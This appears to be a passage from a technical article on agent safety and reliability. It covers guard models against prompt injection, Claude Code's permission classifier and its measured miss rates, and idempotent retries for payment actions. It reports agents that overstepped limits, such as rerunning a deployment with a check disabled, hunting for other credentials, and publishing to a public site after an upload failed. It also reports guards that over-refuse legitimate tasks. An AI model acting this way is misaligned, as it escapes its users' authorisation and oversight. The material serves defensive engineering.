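The attack measure is the share of successful attacks in the first two rows and a score for malicious actions in the third. The headline result, a 77.3% reduction in attack success with a 2.8-point drop in task completion, is an average over AgentDojo and AgentDyn only. On AgentHarm, the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks fell by 18 points, which is a large loss for an agent whose users are mostly honest.

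StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per call on AgentDojo, or about 2.5 seconds per task, which was 7.24% of the total task time. It also generated about 825 tokens per task.

The training method also shows how much false blocks matter. Before the last stage of training, the model was much better at recognising unsafe actions than safe ones. Zheng and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that gives more weight to whichever kind of action the model currently misjudges more often. The weighted version raised task completion by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, and attack success by only 0.3 points on each.

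Guards that stop similar numbers of attacks can differ in how much legitimate work they prevent. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, compares two guards on AgentDojo. The first let through 4 of 64 attacks and the second let through 2, but the agent completed only 13 of 32 legitimate tasks with the first and 22 with the second, compared with 23 with no guard. A false block does not always make a tool call fail. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks what a tool does on the computer while the tool runs. It wrongly denied something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of those calls failed, because most tools could work without the denied operation.

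ToolSafe and StepGuard mainly measure malicious requests and injected instructions, not retries. Neither shows how often a reviewing model stops a second charge after a timeout, or stops an agent from repeating a call that cannot succeed. A model trained to spot attacks may well approve a duplicate charge because it looks like what the customer asked for.

*AgentGuard* (2026) comes somewhat closer to ordinary agent mistakes, with a guard that learned from anomalous runs of coding agents. Adding the guard to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cut the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7% in 300 runs on 100 tasks. Overall task success rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 49% to 42%, and the guarded agent refused too much in 19.3% of runs. The share of abnormal runs still doesn't measure how many harmful retries occurred.

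### Stopping the run or letting the agent revise

When a reviewing model flags an action, the scaffold can end the run or return the feedback to the agent and let it continue. Mou and colleagues compared these approaches, using TS-Guard as the reviewer in both. The version that stopped runs used LlamaFirewall, an existing guard framework that ends a run when it detects an attack.

| Agent and attack | Legitimate tasks completed, no guard | Stop the run | Return feedback |
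|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's request | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, attack in a tool result | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, attack in the user's request | 18.8% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, attack in a tool result | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% |

Returning feedback led to more completed tasks in every row, and the share of successful attacks was at most 1.5 points higher than with stopping. Agents completed fewer tasks with stopping than with no guard, because stopping abandons the legitimate part of a task along with the attack. The comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also filters the agent's inputs with a separate model. The two agents were also weak by late-2026 standards. Zheng and colleagues' newer agent completed 89.7% of AgentDojo tasks without any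 guard, which leaves little room for feedback to improve task completion.

Feedback works better when it explains the objection. In the last condition in the table, attacks succeeded in 86.5% of cases without a guard, 26.0% when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7.0% when it received the full analysis. On AgentDojo, returning the analysis lengthened the input by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen, but both agents finished in fewer steps, probably because they wasted fewer on the attackers' goals.

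The billing agent can tell that it needs to check the payment's status if the refusal reads "blocked because an earlier charge for this invoice has no confirmed result," but it has to guess if the refusal reads only "blocked as unsafe." Stopping the agent still makes sense if its next attempt could be disastrous, or if it can do nothing useful until someone steps in.

### A permission classifier in daily use

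Claude Code has an automatic permission mode with published error rates. It began as an alternative to asking the user before each risky action, and by version 2.1.283 it was the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts actions:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without a review. So do actions that the user has allowed by a narrow rule.
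2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a review, because version control lets the user inspect them later.
3. Everything else goes to a reviewing model. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The reviewing model works in two stages. It first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. It considers the same material again, with written reasoning, only if it flagged the action in the first stage. Anthropic measured both stages on real tool calls from its employees, on dangerous actions that its agents had attempted, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

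| | Valid actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history.

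With these rates and the other numbers unchanged, the review rule gives a break-even harm of about 10 dollars for both stages together and 95 dollars for the first stage alone. But the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. When the harm exceeds roughly 775 dollars, these extra misses cost more than the false blocks the second stage avoids, so the first stage alone is the better choice. A builder could therefore use both stages for most tools and only the first stage for the few that can do serious damage.

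Several of the incidents behind this design were harmful retries. One agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with the check turned off. Another hit a login error and started searching for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. A reviewing model suits damaging substitutes like these because each new action looks suspicious in itself.

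The same design is poorly suited to catching duplicate actions. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and it removes the results because they may contain injected instructions. If a charge times out and the agent repeats it, the reviewer receives two identical calls and no record of the timeout.

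A builder can fill this gap with facts that code looks up. Anthropic later did this for some commands. For example, the classifier now receives the current state of the code repository when a command could discard unsaved work. For a charge, code could look up the invoice's status and any earlier attempts whose outcome is unknown.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the scaffold stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process. False blocks alone should rarely trigger either limit. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 valid calls to reach 20, though an agent that repeats a wrongly blocked call could quickly reach three in a row.

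Outside tests of the same system gave much worse figures. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 scenarios with deliberately ambiguous instructions and labelled the 253 resulting actions. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 19.8% of those that didn't. About 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because the agent used tools that skip the review, such as edits to project files. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it.

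The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's cases come from ordinary work at one company, while Ji and colleagues wrote theirs to make authorisation hard to judge. Anthropic has also since strengthened the classifier with help from the testing company Apollo Research, and the share of Apollo's synthetic attacks that got past it fell from 12% to 7%. Still, a miss rate measured on someone else's traffic is a weak guide to one's own, and which tools are reviewed can matter as much as which model reviews them.

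### Asking a person

A scaffold can also hold an action until a person approves it. In AEGIS, the agent pauses while it waits, and the gateway shows the reviewer the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for concern. The scaffold checks for an answer every two seconds and waits up to five minutes. If 4 of a task's 100 actions need approval and each answer takes three minutes, the agent spends 12 minutes waiting.

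People also stop paying attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they review a few larger decisions more closely than many small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

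Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

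The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own data at stake, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting a real business. The experiment also didn't compare how often people and the classifier refuse safe commands. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline over a session fits approval fatigue.

If a person's time costs 60 dollars an hour and a decision takes ten seconds, each review costs about 17 cents. If one action in 200 is harmful and the reviewer catches 17% of the harmful ones, review is worth its cost when a harmful action would do more than about 200 dollars of damage, ignoring false blocks and waiting time. If the reviewer catches only 5%, the threshold rises to about 670 dollars. Unnecessary prompts therefore reduce the value of asking a person to review the actions that need it.

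Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

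For the billing agent, it would be sensible to let code handle ordinary charges, have a model review unusual ones, and ask a person only about large or irreversible actions. The person needs to know about any earlier attempt, because otherwise an approval prompt for a repeated charge looks the same as one for the first. The scaffold should also rerun its precondition checks after approval, since the facts can change during the wait.

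## Reading back before retrying

Precondition checks and reviews happen before an action. If the 400-dollar charge then times out, the scaffold has to determine whether the customer has already paid. It can often do this with a read-back, which checks the action's postcondition. Here, the postcondition is that the payment service has a completed charge for the invoice.

### The procedure

Verify-before-retry works like this:

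1. Classify the response as a success, a definite failure or an ambiguous result. Only an ambiguous result needs the remaining steps.
2. Wait, so that a completed action has time to show up in queries.
3. Test the postcondition with a read-only query.
4. If the postcondition holds, report success and don't repeat the action. If the query rules the action out, send it again and go back to step 1. If the query settles neither, wait longer and read again. When the time for this runs out, report the outcome as unknown.

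In code, with at most one retry:

```python
def charge_with_readback(call, max_retries=1):
    for attempt in range(max_retries + 1):
        sent_at = now()
        outcome = classify(payments.charge(call))
        if outcome != "ambiguous":
            return outcome              # "success" or "failure"

        for delay in (2, 8, 30, 120):   # seconds
            sleep(delay)
            answer = verify_charge(call, sent_at)
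            if answer is True:
                return "success"
            if answer is False:
                break                   # ruled out, so another attempt is safe
        else:
            return "unknown"            # no read settled the matter
    return "failure"                    # the last attempt was ruled out too
```

Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that follows this procedure, but their printed algorithm has two flaws that a builder shouldn't copy. With one retry allowed, as in their tests, the loop ends as soon as it sends the retry and returns a failure without reading the response. It also returns a failure if every read was inconclusive. In both cases, the wrapper reports a failed charge to the model when the charge may have gone through, and the model may well call the tool again.

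The function above controls only its own retries. If the model receives "unknown" and requests the same charge in its next turn, the function starts afresh and sends it. The scaffold therefore has to record which calls ended without a clear outcome and run the read-back before allowing an identical call. Li built a version of the wrapper that does this.

### Sorting the responses

The categories below draw on documentation from gRPC, a common framework for calls between programs (*Status Codes*), and Stripe, a payment service (*Advanced error handling*).

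| Response | Did the action take effect? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid argument, missing parameter or invalid credentials | No | Correct the request |
| `FAILED_PRECONDITION`, for example when deleting a folder that isn't empty | No | Fix the state first |
| 429, too many requests | No | Pause, then send again |
| 409, if it means that the first request is still executing | Not yet known | Wait |
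| `DEADLINE_EXCEEDED`, or a lost connection | Possibly | Read back |
| 500, server error | Possibly | Read back |
| `UNAVAILABLE` | Possibly | Read back if a repeat could do harm |

A scaffold should treat any error code its builder didn't anticipate as ambiguous. If the action had definitely failed, this adds a wait and a query, but mistaking an ambiguous result for a definite failure and retrying can charge a customer twice.

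The same response can also mean something different on a retry. "Already exists" is a failure when an agent first tries to create a record, but on a retry after a timeout, it probably means that the first attempt worked. The scaffold should therefore read the record before it reports anything.

Mansoor and colleagues point out that a service may report success after carrying out only part of a compound action. Their algorithm would miss this because it accepts any success response without reading back the state. For important actions, it's worth testing the postcondition even after a reported success.

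### Why the verifier needs a third answer

If the query finds the charge, no retry is needed, but if it finds nothing, the charge may have gone through without being visible yet. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* gives examples from the company's service for renting virtual machines. A program that creates a machine and immediately asks about it can get a "not found" error, although the machine exists. After a command to shut a machine down, the same error can appear while the machine could still be running. AWS recommends repeating the query, with waits that grow from a couple of seconds to a few minutes.

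Mansoor and colleagues' verifier can return true, false or unknown because, with only two answers, a builder would have to treat "nothing found yet" as true or false. Treating it as false leads to duplicate charges, and treating it as true leaves some customers uncharged.

Suppose 100 charges time out. Fifty requests never reached the payment service, 45 went through but lost their confirmation, and 5 are still in a queue. Immediately retrying all 100 creates 50 duplicates. If the scaffold reads back before the completed charges are visible, it finds none, retries all 100 and creates the same 50 duplicates. If it treats the charges as unknown until the completed ones have had time to appear, it finds the 45 and retries only the other 55, which creates 5 duplicates from the queued requests.

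Concluding "false", meaning that the original attempt had no effect, requires much stronger evidence than a "not found" result. Liu and colleagues argue that without a valid idempotency key, a retry is justified only if the original attempt has ended and had no effect in every history that fits the evidence. Similarly, an older version of the HTTP standard, quoted in Nottingham's draft on retries, barred clients from automatically repeating a non-idempotent request unless they knew that the repeat was harmless in that case or could detect that the service had never applied the original.

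### What the verifier should test

The simplest verifier checks only whether a record exists, so it passes after a partial write, such as when the service created the invoice row but failed before filling in the amount. Mansoor and colleagues' postcondition for this step requires the row to exist with the right invoice number and amount. As with preconditions, someone has to write these conditions for each tool.

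The verifier can also match the wrong record. If a customer owes 400 dollars on each of two invoices, a verifier that checks only the customer and the amount would accept a completed charge for the first invoice as evidence that the second had been charged. Stripe recommends that developers store their own identifier in the metadata of each new object, which lets the verifier match the object to the request that created it. The *Developer Guide* for FoundationDB, an open-source database, similarly suggests writing a unique key along with the data, so that a later attempt can look for the key.

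A verifier for the charge could look like this, with `None` standing for unknown:

```python
def verify_charge(call, sent_at):
    try:
        charges = payments.list_charges(call.customer)
    except ServiceError:
        return None                     # the query itself failed

    ours = [c for c in charges
            if c.metadata.get("step_id") == call.step_id]
    if ours:
        complete = any(c.invoice_id == call.invoice_id
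                       and c.amount == call.amount
                       and c.status == "paid" for c in ours)
        return True if complete else None

    if now() < sent_at + PROCESSING_LIMIT + READ_LAG:
        return None                     # too early to rule the charge out
    return False
```

The check returns "unknown" when a record is incomplete, because resending the whole request could create a second record. If the record stays incomplete, the scaffold should fill in the missing parts or hand the case to a person.

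The last test uses the longest time the service can spend on a request and the longest delay before a completed charge appears in the list. If the service has no documented processing limit, this function can never return `False`. Many builders would then assume a limit of a minute or so, and the risk of that depends on how late a request can still take effect.

### How much reading back reduced duplicates

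Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper in a simulator with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, set the customer's status to active and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to update an invoice row, create a corresponding record and mark that record as recorded.

The simulator injected timeouts after the server had received a request, delays before a write became visible, partial writes, and conflicts with other changes. Timeouts had a probability of 5% at the low fault level, 20% at medium and 35% at high. The other faults also became more common, with delayed visibility rising from 5% to 25%. Each method had 25 runs per task and fault level, 300 in total, and could retry each operation once.

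| Task | Faults | Success, direct retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, direct retry | Duplicates, wrapper | *p* for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
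| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The duplicate columns give the share of runs with at least one repeated side effect. At the high fault level, the wrapper reduced this share from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%, the only significant change in success.

According to the paper's summary, the reduction in duplicates is significant in every setting, but two of the six results narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level. This matters little for the overall finding, because all six differences are in the same direction and pooling the two tasks would bring the p-values for both the low and the medium level well below 5%.

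The small samples matter more for estimating how many duplicates would remain. If the true duplicate rate were *r*, the chance of seeing none in 25 runs would be (1 − *r*)<sup>25</sup>, which falls below 5% only when *r* exceeds about 11%. The zeros at the low fault level are therefore compatible with a duplicate in one run out of nine. At the high level, the observed rate was 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 9% to 39%.

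The design of the comparison also favours the wrapper. The baseline agent was instructed to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Without those instructions, it might have checked on its own. The wrapper sent a key with every attempt, so some of its advantage may come from the keys rather than the read-back.

It's unclear why the wrapper still allowed duplicates in up to a fifth of runs. A service that honours keys would have merged identical repeats. Perhaps the simulated tools didn't honour them, or the model made a new call after the wrapper reported a failure.

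The fault rates were also far higher than a healthy service would produce. Even the low level was 50 times the 0.1% rate of misleading timeouts that AWS gives as an example of a tolerable rate. The relative reduction in duplicates may carry over to a real service, but the absolute numbers won't.

### Whether the retry is worth making

Mansoor and colleagues also compared the full wrapper with a version that checks after an ambiguous result but never retries, and reports a failure if it can't confirm the action. They tested this version on the customer task at the medium fault level.

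| Method | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did at least as well as the full procedure, so there is no sign that the retry helped. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for this comparison, but with 50 runs per method, the gap between 80% and 72% would be only four runs, so it may well be chance.

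The simulator's design probably explains much of this. Its timeouts occurred after the server had begun or finished processing the request, so few timed-out requests were lost and few needed a retry. On a network that often drops requests before they arrive, never retrying would leave much more work undone.

The success rates in this comparison may also not show how often the agent failed to finish the task. Each method's success and duplicate rates add up to 100%, which suggests that a run counted as successful whenever it contained no duplicate. The main experiment must have defined success differently, because the wrapped agent succeeded in all 25 high-fault runs of the customer task there but repeated a side effect in five of them.

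A builder can decide whether to retry by comparing the two possible mistakes. Let *a* be the chance that the original will never take effect, given that the read-back found nothing. If a missing action costs *M* and a duplicate costs *D*, then retrying is cheaper on average when

***a*·*M* > (1 − *a*)·*D*.**

In the example with 100 timeouts, 50 of the 55 charges still missing after a properly timed read-back were lost, so *a* is about 0.91. Retrying is then better unless a duplicate does more than ten times as much harm as a missing charge. That is probably true of a late receipt or an unpaid invoice that someone will notice within days, and less clearly true of a second deployment to a live system. If the scaffold reads too early to see any completed charge, *a* is 0.5, and retrying is better only if a missing charge does more harm than a duplicate.

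Newer models gain less from the wrapper because they often read back without it. Li added his version, which sends no keys, to four models. The weakest model's exactly-once success rose from 59% to 62%, and the other three changed by at most one percentage point. The wrapper also increased token use only slightly, from 15,500 to about 15,700 tokens per run.

### When the original request lands late

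The 5 charges still in the queue became duplicates even though the scaffold waited and checked. Here is how that happens with a single charge, next to a case in which the network lost the request:

| Seconds since the first request | What the agent does and sees | Charges if the request was lost | Charges if the request is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the charge | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Gets a timeout | 0 | 0 |
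| 12 | Reads back and finds no charge | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | Sends the charge again and gets a confirmation | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | Reads back, finds one charge and reports success | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | Has moved on to other work | 1 | 2 |

The agent sees the same things in both cases for the first 89 seconds. The second read-back shows exactly one charge, which is true at that moment.

In one of Li's recorded runs, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a product announcement on a simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, published the announcement again, listed the posts once more and reported the task as completed. But the first request was still being processed and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault but contacted a simulated human operator instead of publishing again, and the announcement appeared only once.

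Longer waits or more careful reads can't fully solve this. Li proves it for any policy that decides what to do only from what it observes, when the action isn't idempotent and the service accepts no key:

1. Suppose the policy always completes the task within *T* seconds of the timeout if the original request was lost. It can only do so by sending the request again, so it must retry within those *T* seconds.
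2. Now suppose the original isn't lost but lands more than *T* + *L* seconds after the timeout, where *L* is the delay before a write becomes visible.
3. Until the retry, the policy sees the same timeout and the same empty reads as in the first case. Since it has the same information, it does the same thing and retries.
4. The original then lands as well, and the action has happened twice.

For any *T*, a long enough delay will cause a duplicate. Randomising the decision doesn't help either. By the same reasoning, a policy that retries in 70% of cases where the request was lost also retries in 70% of cases where it is delayed long enough. The policy therefore leaves the task undone in 30% of the lost cases and duplicates the action in 70% of the cases with a long enough delay.

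An agent that never retries avoids the duplicate, but it doesn't complete the task when the request was lost. Asking a person helps if that person can see what is still in the service's queue. Someone who can only run the same queries as the agent can't tell whether the request was lost either.

### What a known limit changes

The proof depends on the original request being able to take effect arbitrarily late. If the service guarantees that it finishes or abandons every request within *B* seconds of sending, the scaffold can wait *B* + *L* seconds after sending the request and then read once. An empty result then rules the action out, so the retry is safe.

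For example, if the payment service abandons unfinished charges after 60 seconds and its list of charges lags by up to 20 seconds, the scaffold should read the list 80 seconds after sending the charge. In the timeline above, the service would have abandoned the original charge at 60 seconds, and only the retry would have gone through. Waiting only for the 20-second lag wouldn't be enough, because the lag starts when the charge takes effect, which may be long after the client has timed out.

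The service has to guarantee the limit, because a limit estimated from all charges is much less reliable for the ones that time out. Suppose only 0.01% of charges take longer than 60 seconds, and the client times out on the slowest 0.1%. One in ten of the timed-out charges is then still running after a minute. According to Li, few services document a limit, and none of the simulated services in his experiments did.

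Two FoundationDB errors leave the client not knowing whether a transaction took effect, but reading back makes a retry safe after only one of them. With `commit_unknown_result`, the database guarantees that the transaction is no longer in progress, so a client can look for the transaction's unique key and safely retry if the key isn't there. With `transaction_timed_out`, the transaction may still take effect later, and FoundationDB's *Automatic Idempotency* recommends not retrying. A scaffold that turned both into a generic "database error" would lose the information it needs to decide whether to retry. FoundationDB's standard retry loop repeats a transaction after `commit_unknown_result` without looking for the key, so the builder has to put that check inside the transaction.

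A service can also offer a status query that settles the outcome instead of just observing it. Oracle (2019) describes one such database feature, Transaction Guard. Oracle explains that an ordinary check is unreliable because the transaction could commit immediately afterwards. After an error, an application using Transaction Guard asks for the outcome of its last transaction. If the answer is "uncommitted", the database keeps the transaction uncommitted, so the application can safely submit it again. Li's proof doesn't apply here because the query does more than observe.

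Transaction Guard is off by default, keeps outcomes for 24 hours unless the operator changes this, and covers only work inside the database. It can't show whether a card payment at another company went through. An idempotency key is the usual remedy for that.

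## Making a repeated request harmless with idempotency keys

If both requests in the timeline of the late charge had carried the same idempotency key, the payment service would have charged the card for whichever arrived first and treated the other as a duplicate. The agent wouldn't have needed to know whether its first request was lost or late.

### What the client and the service each do

For the 400-dollar charge, the exchange works like this:

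1. The scaffold creates a key, saves it, and sends it along with the charge.
2. The service looks the key up in its records. If the key is new, the service stores it and starts the charge. The lookup and the storing have to be one indivisible step, because otherwise two copies that arrive together could both find nothing and both charge the card.
3. When the charge is finished, the service stores its response next to the key.
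4. If the response never reaches the scaffold, the scaffold sends the same request with the same key. The service returns the stored response and leaves the card alone.

Services handle idempotency keys differently, so for now a builder has to look up the rules of each one. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe stores the first response, whether it was a success or an error, rejects a repeat whose parameters have changed, and can drop a key once it is at least 24 hours old. It stores nothing if the parameters fail validation or the request conflicts with another one in progress, so a client can retry those requests. Under Lead Bank's *Idempotent Requests*, keys last 48 hours, and after some failures the bank may attempt the operation again instead of replaying the error. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises a key for only 30 minutes. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*,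 by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes a common format, but it was still an IETF draft in October 2026.

If the first charge request ends in a 500 error, Stripe returns the same 500 for every repeat under that key, so resending the request can't show whether the customer has paid. Switching to a new key removes the protection against a duplicate charge. The scaffold should look up the charge first and use a new key only once it has confirmed that the charge didn't go through.

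### Why one key is enough

Li proves that a policy can guarantee exactly one charge, even when a request may land arbitrarily late, by resending the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it. This is simpler than a policy that only reads back, which can't guarantee exactly one charge under that condition.

1. *At most one effect.* Every copy of the request carries the same key, including the late original and any copy that the transport delivers twice. The service carries out each key at most once, so at most one copy has an effect.
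2. *At least one effect.* The scaffold keeps sending until an acknowledgement arrives, and an acknowledgement means that the action has taken effect.

An idempotency key makes it harmless to repeat a request, whether the first attempt was lost, was delayed, arrived twice, or finished without a confirmation. It also works for a batch that stopped halfway, as long as a repeat under the same key resumes where the first attempt stopped.

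The proof assumes that the service keeps every key forever. Real services eventually delete keys, and a copy that arrives after its key is deleted counts as a new request. In one of Li's experiments, the late original requests took between 40 seconds and two hours, with delays distributed log-uniformly. If a service deleted keys after 30 minutes, about 27% of these originals would arrive too late to be recognised (ln(7,200/1,800) / ln(7,200/40)). Li chose that distribution to represent very uneven delays, and the share should be far lower for a healthy payment service, but the retention period still has to be longer than the slowest request.

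The second step also assumes that an acknowledgement eventually comes. A scaffold that stops after five attempts may have to report the outcome as unknown, but it can safely resume later if it has kept the key and the service still recognises it.

### How to build the key

A retry must carry the same key as the original request, and each different action needs its own key. Models don't do this reliably. In Li's experiments, 432 retries after late commits reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In two others, the model made up a new key, for example by appending `-retry1`, and both charged or posted twice. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt that had no key, and 68% of them produced a duplicate. Li recommends that the scaffold fix one key per intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies on a retry.

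The scaffold can compute the key from the request. Mansoor and colleagues use

*k* = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket).

A hash turns any input into a short string that stays the same for the same input and changes if the input changes at all. The hashed input can include a time bucket, which is the clock time rounded down, for instance to the hour. AWS's agent guidance, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, describes a hash of the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body, without the time. A third option is a key that identifies the workflow step the action belongs to, regardless of the action's content.

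Here is how these keys work out in three situations, assuming that the first request always goes through:

- *The clock moves on.* The agent sends the charge at 10:59:55, gets a timeout at 11:00:05 and sends it again.
- *The wording changes.* The first call describes the charge as "Invoice 1042" and the second as "Payment for invoice 1042".
- *The customer wants two.* A customer buys two 400-dollar gift cards, and the agent makes two identical charges, at 11:10 and 11:11.

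| Key | The clock moves on | The wording changes | The customer wants two |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random value for each attempt | Charged twice | Charged twice | Two charges, as intended |
| Hash of agent, action, payload and hour | Charged twice | Charged twice | Only one charge |
| Hash of workflow, action and payload | Charged once | Charged twice | Only one charge |
| Identifier of the workflow step | Charged once | Charged once | Two charges, as intended |

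Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper uses the same key for all its own retries, so their formula fails only when the key is computed again, which happens if the process restarts or the model makes a fresh call.

If a retry comes *d* seconds after the original and the bucket lasts *W* seconds, the chance of crossing a boundary is *d*/*W*. With an hourly bucket, a retry after 15 seconds has a 0.4% chance. If the scaffold waits 80 seconds for a reliable read-back before retrying, the chance is 2% with an hourly bucket and 27% with a five-minute one. Longer buckets reduce this risk but merge more actions that were meant to be separate. With a daily bucket, a customer couldn't buy the same thing twice in one day.

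Wrongly merged charges are also hard to notice. When the agent requests the second gift card, the service returns the stored success response from the first, so the agent reports that both are paid.

Rewording is a bigger problem for agents than for ordinary programs, which resend exactly what they sent before. A model writes its arguments again each time, and writing an amount as 400.00 instead of 400 changes the hash. Emailed receipts are even more of a problem because the model will rarely write the same text twice. A step key doesn't change with the wording, but Stripe would reject the reworded charge because its parameters differ from the original's. The scaffold therefore needs to save the first request and resend it.

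### Recognising the same step in an agent loop

Step keys are easy to assign in a workflow that a programmer has written out, where the charge is always step three. In an agent loop with no fixed steps, a retry by the model is another tool call with its own identifier. A key tied to that identifier would change with every retry and would not prevent a duplicate charge.

The scaffold therefore has to work out whether a new call continues an earlier one. One workable approach is to list, for each tool, the fields that identify what the action is for, such as the invoice number for a charge. When a call matches an earlier one on those fields, the scaffold looks at how the earlier one ended:

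- If the outcome is unknown, it resends the saved request with the old key.
- If the earlier call definitely failed, it creates a new key, since the service might otherwise just replay the failure.
- If the earlier call succeeded, it returns the saved result and doesn't charge again.

The two gift cards then need separate order numbers, or the scaffold will merge them as the hash did. An invoice that a customer should only ever pay once already has a suitable identifier. A key derived from the invoice number even protects against someone starting the whole workflow a second time, which a key based on the workflow run does not. (Stripe advises against putting personal data such as email addresses in a key.)

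### A ledger, and the crash it can't resolve

All of this requires storage that survives a crash. The usual form is a ledger, in which the scaffold records an action as pending, carries it out, and then records the result:

```python
def charge_once(step_id, call):
    # Fetch this step's entry, or create it, in one indivisible operation
    entry = ledger.get_or_create(step_id, key=str(uuid4()),
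                                 request=call, status="pending")
    if entry.status == "done":
        return entry.result

    result = payments.charge(entry.request, idempotency_key=entry.key)

    if classify(result) != "ambiguous":
        ledger.update(step_id, status="done", result=result)
    return result
```

The key is random, but every retry uses the same one because the scaffold saves it before the first attempt. AWS's guidance describes checking for a stored result, running the operation if there is none, and then recording the result. If nothing is recorded until the operation finishes, two parallel retries can both find no stored result and both run the operation.

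A crash can interrupt this function at four points:

| Moment of the crash | Ledger entry after the restart | Has the customer paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scaffold saves the entry | None | No |
| After saving the entry, before the charge | Pending | No |
| After the charge, before saving the result | Pending | Yes |
| After saving the result | Done | Yes |

The two middle rows leave the same entry, so the restarted scaffold can't tell them apart and has the same problem as after a timeout. If the request carried a key that the service honours, the scaffold can safely resend it in both cases. Otherwise, the ledger only shows which actions to look into.

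Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 crashes at each of these points in the ledger of *Atomix*, their system for grouping an agent's actions into transactions. No action happened twice, but all 50 actions were lost at each of the first two points. This is what we would expect from a ledger that doesn't resend pending actions.

The ambiguity disappears if the action and the ledger share a database. For example, a scaffold marking an invoice as paid can update the invoice and the ledger entry in a single transaction, so that either both changes happen or neither does. A card payment processed by another company can't be part of that transaction.

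### What agent frameworks leave to the tool's author

Several frameworks offer durable execution, which saves a program's progress so that it can continue after a crash. They generally rerun part of the program and use saved results for the steps that had finished. A step that had started but not finished runs again, which can duplicate a charge that went through before the crash.

LangGraph is a framework for building agents as a graph of steps, or nodes. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, an interrupted run resumes at the start of the node where it stopped, rather than at the exact line. Suppose one node charges a card and then emails the receipt. If the process crashes while sending the email, the node charges the card again when it resumes. The developer can prevent this by wrapping each action in a separate "task", whose saved result LangGraph reuses. But a task that crashed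 halfway still runs again, so LangChain tells developers to use idempotency keys or check for existing results.

LangGraph also has a setting for how often it saves progress. The fastest mode saves only when the run ends or pauses, so after a crash there is no record of the charge. The safest mode saves every step before the next one starts, which makes the run somewhat slower.

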